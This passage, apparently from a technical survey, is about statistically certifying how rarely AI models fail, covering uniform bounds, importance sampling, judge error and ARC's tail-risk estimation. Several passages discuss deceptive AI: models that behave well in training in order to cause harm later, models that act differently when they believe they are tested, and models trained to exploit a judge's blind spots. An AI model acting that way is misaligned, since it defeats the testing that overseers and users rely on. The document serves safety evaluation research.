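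This inequality also helps when the source of cases drifts during a test. Suppose each case's distribution function is within d of the target at every threshold. The average of these functions is then also within d of the target, so the inequality with the factor of e gives a margin of d + 0.015 for 10,000 cases at δ = 0.05. *Welfare Distribution in Two-sided Random Matching Markets* (2023) proves a lemma for the same situation, but its margin is wider, at 2d + 0.044.

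The number of problems limits how precisely a tester can estimate performance on new problems, and rerunning the old ones cannot remove that limit. Ye simulated benchmarks of 1,000 problems and estimated roughly what share a model can solve within a given number of attempts. As the runs per problem rose from 32 to 512, the median width of Ye's interval for the fixed problems fell from 0.149 to 0.032, while the narrowest interval with a finite-sample guarantee for new problems fell from 0.241 to 0.089. Even an analyst who knew the model's exact chance of solving each of the 1,000 problems would need an interval 0.057 wide for new problems. All the figures for new problems assume that the 1,000 problems are a random draw. If an editor picked them for being interesting or hard, the tester also needs a value of η.

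### Several models, one test set

Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model, each on its own 10,000 cases, and all of them have the same true S(0.5). The company computes a binomial upper bound on S(0.5) for each version, with a failure probability of 5%, and releases the version with the lowest bound. Since the true values are equal, the lowest bound belongs to the version with the luckiest cases. It is false if any of the 100 bounds is false, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If all the versions face the same cases, the errors in their bounds are correlated and the probability is lower, but the company doesn't know by how much.

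Giving each candidate a failure probability of δ/100 solves this, whatever the dependence between candidates. The number of cases needed for a given DKW margin rises by a factor of ln(100/0.05)/ln(1/0.05), or about 2.5. To keep the margin at 0.0122, the company needs 25,400 cases per version, or 2.5 million runs in all. Alternatively, it can test each version on 1,000 cases, choose a winner, and certify only that version on 10,000 fresh cases, which takes 110,000 runs in all. If the winner then fails, the company has no certified runner-up.

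StepCOPS, the method of Shihab and colleagues, lies between these two approaches. Its scores run from 0 to 100 with higher being better, and it certifies a floor that at most 10% of a candidate's scores fall below. It works as follows:

1. Score every candidate on 4,000 prompts and propose its 7.5th percentile as its floor.
2. Score every candidate on 2,500 fresh prompts and count the scores below the proposed floor.
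3. For each candidate, calculate the probability of a count this low or lower if 10% of its scores were truly below the floor.
4. Sort the K candidates by this probability. Certify the first if its probability is at most δ/K, the next if its probability is at most δ/(K − 1), and so on, and stop at the first one that misses its limit.
5. Release the candidate with the highest certified floor, or none if no floor is high enough.

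The increasing limits in step 4 come from Holm's procedure (1979). Suppose j of the proposed floors are too high. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least j candidates remain, so the limit is at most δ/j. By the union bound, the chance that any of the j meets such a limit is at most δ, so the chance of accepting a floor that is too high is also at most δ.

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on 24 combinations of model and settings, with prompts from 11 benchmarks. Over 500 trials, the floor of the chosen candidate was valid 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. The floor was 1.5 points higher than with an equal division of δ, and the method released nothing in 2.4% of trials. They also give a DKW version but prefer exact binomial calculations. For 24 candidates and 2,500 prompts, DKW sets the floor at the sample's 6.3% quantile, while the binomial distribution allows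 roughly the 8.3% quantile.

The tester cannot divide δ among the candidates if they form a continuous family, such as all weighted sums of several scores. *A Uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2025) bounds the largest gap over all thresholds and all members of such a family together. For weighted sums of d scores, the margin is proportional to √(d/n), and for smaller families it depends on a measure of the family's size. The theorem requires that scores have thin tails and that no single value occurs with substantial probability. The paper proves that if some value does occur with substantial probability, the gap can stay large for some small families however many cases the tester has. A judge with five possible scores therefore breaks this condition. The theorem's constants are also unspecified, so it cannot provide a margin for an actual certificate.

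### Looking at the results as they arrive

A tester who recalculates the ordinary DKW bound after every case and stops when it looks good enough has many chances to get a false bound. If testing continues indefinitely, a false bound is certain to appear at some point, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the largest gap between the empirical and true distribution functions, multiplied by √n, eventually exceeds any fixed number. The repair described in an earlier section requires the tester to fix the stages in advance. A time-uniform bound holds at every sample size at once, so the tester can check it after every case and stop for any reason.

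For one threshold, this costs surprisingly little. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, start from a betting argument like the one in the DKW proof, except that the gambler bets as cases arrive and not as the threshold falls. For any λ > 0 fixed beforehand, this gives a margin after n cases of

ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8, for all n at once.

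With λ = 0.049, the margin after 10,000 cases is 0.0122, the same as Hoeffding's. After 2,500 cases it is 0.0306, compared with Hoeffding's 0.0245, and after 40,000 it is 0.0077, compared with 0.0061. The margin is noticeably wider than Hoeffding's only when the sample size is far from the planned 10,000.

Howard and Ramdas prove that a two-sided margin of 0.85√((ln ln(en) + 8.12)/n) also covers every threshold at δ = 0.05.

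| Cases n | Two-sided DKW margin, one look | Margin valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0430 | 0.0858 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0275 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |

The margin is about twice as wide, so the tester needs about four times as many cases for the same precision. Maillard also extends the exact bounds for part of the scale so that they hold at all sample sizes at once.

These results still need i.i.d. cases, but in live monitoring, users may change their behaviour in response to the model's earlier answers. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023) replaces the single distribution function with a running average, over past cases, of the probability that each case's loss would be at most t, given everything that came before it. The observed share of losses at or below t need not approach this average at all thresholds at once, so any valid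 band must sometimes be useless.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a band whose margin at each threshold t depends on N, the number of times a new loss has landed between the two earlier losses closest to t on either side. After n losses, the margin is roughly proportional to √((N + ln ln n)/n). For i.i.d. continuous losses, N is at most about 4.3 ln n. With 10,000 cases and a typical N of 18, the margin is about 0.03 if the tester tunes the method for that sample size. An adversary who always places the next loss in the gap around t makes N equal to n, and the band then covers everything from 0 to 1. Even a narrow band describes only the cases that have already arrived, so after a sudden change in users' behaviour, the running average can stay low while the next case is dangerous.

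### The judge makes mistakes

Everything so far treats the recorded loss as the true one, but an automatic judge sometimes gives a harmful answer a low score. Suppose the judge's score is more than h below the true loss in at most a share ζ of cases. If the true loss exceeds t, then either the judge's score exceeds t − h or the case is one of these mistakes. The probability that the true loss exceeds t is therefore at most

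Ŝ(t − h) + ε + ζ

for every t at once, where Ŝ is the observed tail share of the judge's scores. If deployment also differs from the test, the tester adds η. In the invented test, let h = 0.4, ζ = 0.003 and η = 0.02. The observed share above 0.5 is 3%, so the bound on true losses above 0.9 is 6.5%. With a million cases and the same observed share, it would still be 5.4%, because more cases reduce only ε.

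To estimate ζ, people can rate a random sample of the test cases. If they rate 1,000 and find no mistake larger than h, the rule of three gives ζ ≤ 0.3% with 95% confidence, and this bound and the DKW bound hold together with at least 90% confidence. For rare failures, the audit needs as many human ratings as the test it was meant to replace. To show that ζ is at most 0.01%, people would have to rate 30,000 cases without finding such a mistake. If none of those cases had a true loss above t, the ratings would show that the tail probability is at most 0.01% without the judge.

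A limit on the judge's miss rate among harmful answers is easier to obtain. If the judge misses a fraction r of the answers whose true loss exceeds t, it scores the rest above t, so the true tail probability is at most the judge's tail probability divided by 1 − r. Suppose the judge misses 15 of 300 known harmful answers. The binomial upper bound on r is then about 7.6%, which raises the bound on the tail probability at t = 0.5 from 4.23% to 4.58%. This calculation requires the 300 answers to resemble the harmful answers the model produces. If testers collected them from older models or wrote them by hand, the miss rate may be far higher on the new model.

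Shihab and colleagues limit their guarantee to the scores given by a fixed jury of five models, not human judgements of safety. They compare the jury with two other judge models that took no part in the selection. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than human ratings, because similar models may miss the same harmful answers. Training a model to score well with a particular judge may also teach it to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the judge misses, so developers need to measure the judge's miss rate again on the trained model's answers.

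## When the failures that matter are rarer than the test can show

Even if every condition holds and the judge makes no mistakes, the number of cases limits what a tester can certify. Suppose a tester runs a model on a million cases and no loss exceeds the threshold. If the tester fixed that threshold beforehand, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The DKW inequality, which covers every threshold at once, gives a bound of 1.2 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day.

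| Bound after a million clean cases | Failure rate allowed | Failures allowed per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed beforehand | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| Berk–Jones band | under 10 in a million | under 10,000 |
| DKW band | 1.2 in a thousand | 1.2 million |

The model may never fail, but the test cannot rule these numbers out. Certifying at most one failure a day at this scale takes about 3 billion clean cases at one threshold, or three days of use. With DKW it takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ cases.

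### What safety standards and AI rules ask for

Aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on severe failures. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, lists many of them:

| Field | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance (AC 25.1309-1) | Catastrophic, normally the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
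| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per year |
| French nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁵ per year |
| Industrial electronics (IEC 61508, strictest level) | Dangerous failure in continuous use | 10⁻⁸ per hour |

These limits are per hour or per year, so they don't convert directly into a rate per use, and they apply to far worse events than a rude answer. But they show how little testing alone can prove. To demonstrate 10⁻⁹ per hour by the rule of three, an engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation therefore relies on more than test flights. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how its standards require engineers to analyse every function of the aircraft, set an acceptable failure probability for each, and document the software's development from requirements to tests.

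Levy and Perl find no comparable number in the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. All three call for some assessment of risk, but none defines acceptable risk as a number or gives a method for checking it. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should set the acceptable failure probability and that developers should then prove statistically that they meet it. If the authority chose a figure like aviation's, no feasible ordinary test could show compliance.

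### Why ordinary sampling stops near 3/n

A better formula cannot remove this limit. Suppose some method takes n independent cases and gives an upper bound on S(t) that is valid with confidence 1 − δ for every possible model, and suppose it gives the bound u for a model that never fails. Consider a second model that fails with probability p, slightly more than u, and otherwise behaves exactly like the first. It passes the test without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then sees the same kind of results as before and reports u, which is below the true failure rate. Because the method may be wrong with probability at most δ, (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most δ, so u must be at least 1 − δ^(1/n), the exact form of the rule of three.

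If the bound also depends on the exact losses of the clean cases, it can vary from test to test. By the same argument, a valid method can then report a bound below 1/n in at most about 14% of tests of a model that never fails. Lowering the confidence level helps only a little, since the limit is still 0.69/n at 50% confidence.

To do better, the tester needs something beyond the n outputs, such as a way to make failures more common by a known factor, knowledge of the model's internal workings, or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

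### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester samples answers from an altered version of the model in which failures are more common, then weights each answer to correct for the change. If an answer has probability p(x) under the real model and q(x) under the altered one, its weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The tester replaces the weight of every answer that doesn't fail with zero and averages over all the sampled answers. This average has expected value S(t), provided the altered model can produce every failure that the real one can.

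Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An altered version does so in 20% of tries, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as before, so it gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. In 500 draws from the altered version, about 100 answers are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Ordinary sampling needs 1.25 million draws for the same precision.

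Angell and colleagues applied this to five open-weight models and 313 harmful questions. They first used ordinary sampling to show how much a test with one answer per question misses. Olmo 3 7B answered 0.3% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 17.9% of them at least once in 10,000 random answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

They then built altered versions of each model that produced harmful answers more often, and used a tenth of the questions to choose the version whose importance weights should vary least. For each question, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with one from 10,000 ordinary answers, and most pairs agreed closely. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The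 method also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison cannot check the smallest estimates, which go as low as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a question about belittling someone because of their gender. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful ones, and even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. The Phi-4 estimate also depends heavily on the question's wording. When another language model rephrased the question in 25 ways, without trying to get round Phi-4's safeguards, the worst version had an estimated rate of 0.15%, 300 million times as high.

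Importance sampling can also miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose a model fails in two ways, each at a rate of one in a million. The altered version produces the first kind of failure 10,000 times as often and the second no more often than before. In about 99% of tests with 10,000 draws, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 1% or so, it appears with a weight of 1 and makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but most tests give a figure that is too low, with no sign of a problem.

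To guarantee a bound, the tester needs to know the minimum factor by which the altered version raises the probability of any failure. If every failing answer is at least 100 times as likely as before, a million draws from the altered version without a failure bound S(t) at 3 in 100 million, or 30 failures a day at a billion uses a day. The tester can compute the weight of any answer that appears (its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the distribution sampled from), but not the largest weight among failures that never appeared. Drawing a fixed share a of the cases from the original model guarantees that no weight exceeds 1/a. But if no failure appears in n draws, that guarantee alone gives a bound of about 3/(an), which is worse than ordinary sampling.

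For AI agents, the rare event may depend on a long series of actions, so a good altered version is harder to find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, search for one automatically, balancing how much more common the event becomes against how stable the estimate remains.

### Uniform bands for weighted cases

The DKW inequality relies on every case adding exactly 1/n to the observed distribution. A weighted case adds up to W/n, where W is the largest possible weight. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, needed a band for weighted samples because their planning robots represent uncertainty about their surroundings by weighted guesses. They use the same grid argument that gives the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, with Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point. The probability that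 the largest gap exceeds ε is at most

2(⌈4W/ε⌉ + 2) exp(−nε²/(8W²)),

so the margin is roughly proportional to W:

| Cases n | Two-sided DKW margin, no weights | Weighted, W = 2 | Weighted, W = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.157 | 0.784 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.018 | 0.089 |

Importance sampling for rare failures makes this worse, because an altered version that fails more often gives fewer ordinary answers, and those answers get the large weights. A tester who needs only thresholds above some level t₀ can avoid this problem, because the grid step of the proof then involves only the weights of cases with losses above t₀. If the loss is continuous and none of these weights can exceed 0.01, the margin for 10,000 cases is 0.0004 at every threshold above t₀, about 1/35 of the ordinary DKW margin.

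If the weights have no upper limit, the tester can lower every weight above some cap to that cap, as in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026). The tail bound stays valid as long as the tester does not rescale the weights afterwards. Capping can only lower the weighted share of losses at or below t, so a lower bound on that share is still a lower bound on F(t). In effect, the removed weight counts as failures, and the margin grows with the cap instead of with W. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* gives bands for weighted losses that hold at every sample size, and its simulations include weights with infinite variance.

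### Estimates from the model's internals

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to estimate tail probabilities without finding any failures. A team may search for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically and never find one, but its method of generating inputs still has some probability of producing one. ARC is mainly concerned with models that behave well in training in order to cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, and ARC expects it to fail much more often than a harmless model, so a rough estimate could be enough to tell them apart.

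Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three events occur together, each with probability one in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three events separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for the catastrophe itself.

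ARC's simplest method approximates the values at one layer of a network by a multivariate normal distribution, uses that to find the best-fitting normal distribution for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. In ARC's example of how this kind of method fails, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability of a match.

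When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published this plan, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a clear success on simple networks with random weights. Using the same computation as N random samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, a range where sampling is nearly useless. The method depends on the weights being random, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks.

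Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested other methods on small trained language models. They estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next word fragment would be a particular one, with true probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero. A method that splits the model's internal state into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as nine steps of probability 1/10 multiply to 10⁻⁹. When over- and underestimates counted equally, it did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. It did worse when underestimates counted much more. It also depends on a fitted model of the internal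 states, so an error in that fit carries over to the estimate.

None of these figures is an upper bound. In ARC's three-event example, sampling can show only that the probability of catastrophe is at most about one in a million, the probability of the rarest event. If the events always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is that high, a trillion times the estimate. ARC also accepts that accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are computationally infeasible and aims for a reasonable best guess from the available information. A certificate, however, has to be valid even if the analyst has misunderstood the model's structure.

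Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that researchers can find the necessary explanations of a model. Matolcsi points out that someone has to decide which patterns to explain and which to accept as brute facts, and that deception could be among the accepted ones. ARC answered in 2026 that it now plans to explain everything the network computes and to accept only facts about the outside data without explanation. In the same discussion, another ARC researcher listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections.

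### Extrapolating from the observed tail

The remaining approach fits a curve to the largest observed losses and extends it. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, losses above a high level u approximately follow

S(t) = S(u) × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the curve is exponential. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invented losses exceed u = $10,000, and σ is also $10,000. The estimated probability of a loss above $110,000 is then:

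| Shape ξ | Estimated S($110,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 in a million |
| 0.1 | 10 in a million |
| 0.2 | 41 in a million |

With 100 losses above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, and changing ξ by one standard error can change the answer twentyfold. Zhou's pilot study gave a misleading tail shape with the same number of tail losses.

More data would give a more precise estimate of ξ, but it would not show whether the curve holds beyond the largest observed loss. Suppose losses follow an exponential curve, except that a separate fault in the model costs $1 million once in 100,000 cases. A test of 10,000 cases will usually miss the fault, so the fit will show no sign of it, and the true S($110,000) will be more than 20 times the estimate. The models with and without the fault are the same pair as in the argument for the 3/n limit, so no check on the observed losses can determine which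 one the tester has.

Angell and colleagues forecast a different tail risk, that of the worst question among many new ones. If a share F(τ) of questions has a probability of harm of at most τ, the chance that at least one of m new questions exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ᵐ. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 rephrased questions and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the questions at random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 originals. If none of the roughly 2,300 questions in the first part exceeds τ, the observed share is 1, and the formula predicts that no new question will exceed τ, however many follow. Even if those 2,300 were independent, the rule of three would allow up to a 73% chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions exceeds τ.

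The certification method that Levy and Perl recommend, RoMA, also extrapolates. It makes small random changes to an input, records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time, and tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them first if necessary. It then reads the probability of a failure from the normal curve. On small collision-avoidance networks, where exact calculation is possible, its results were within 1% of the true probabilities. Levy and Perl accept that the scores are not always normal, for example when language models face random typing errors. In a normal distribution, a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little over three above it. A goodness-of-fit test on those 1,000 scores therefore cannot show whether the curve is accurate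 at six standard deviations.
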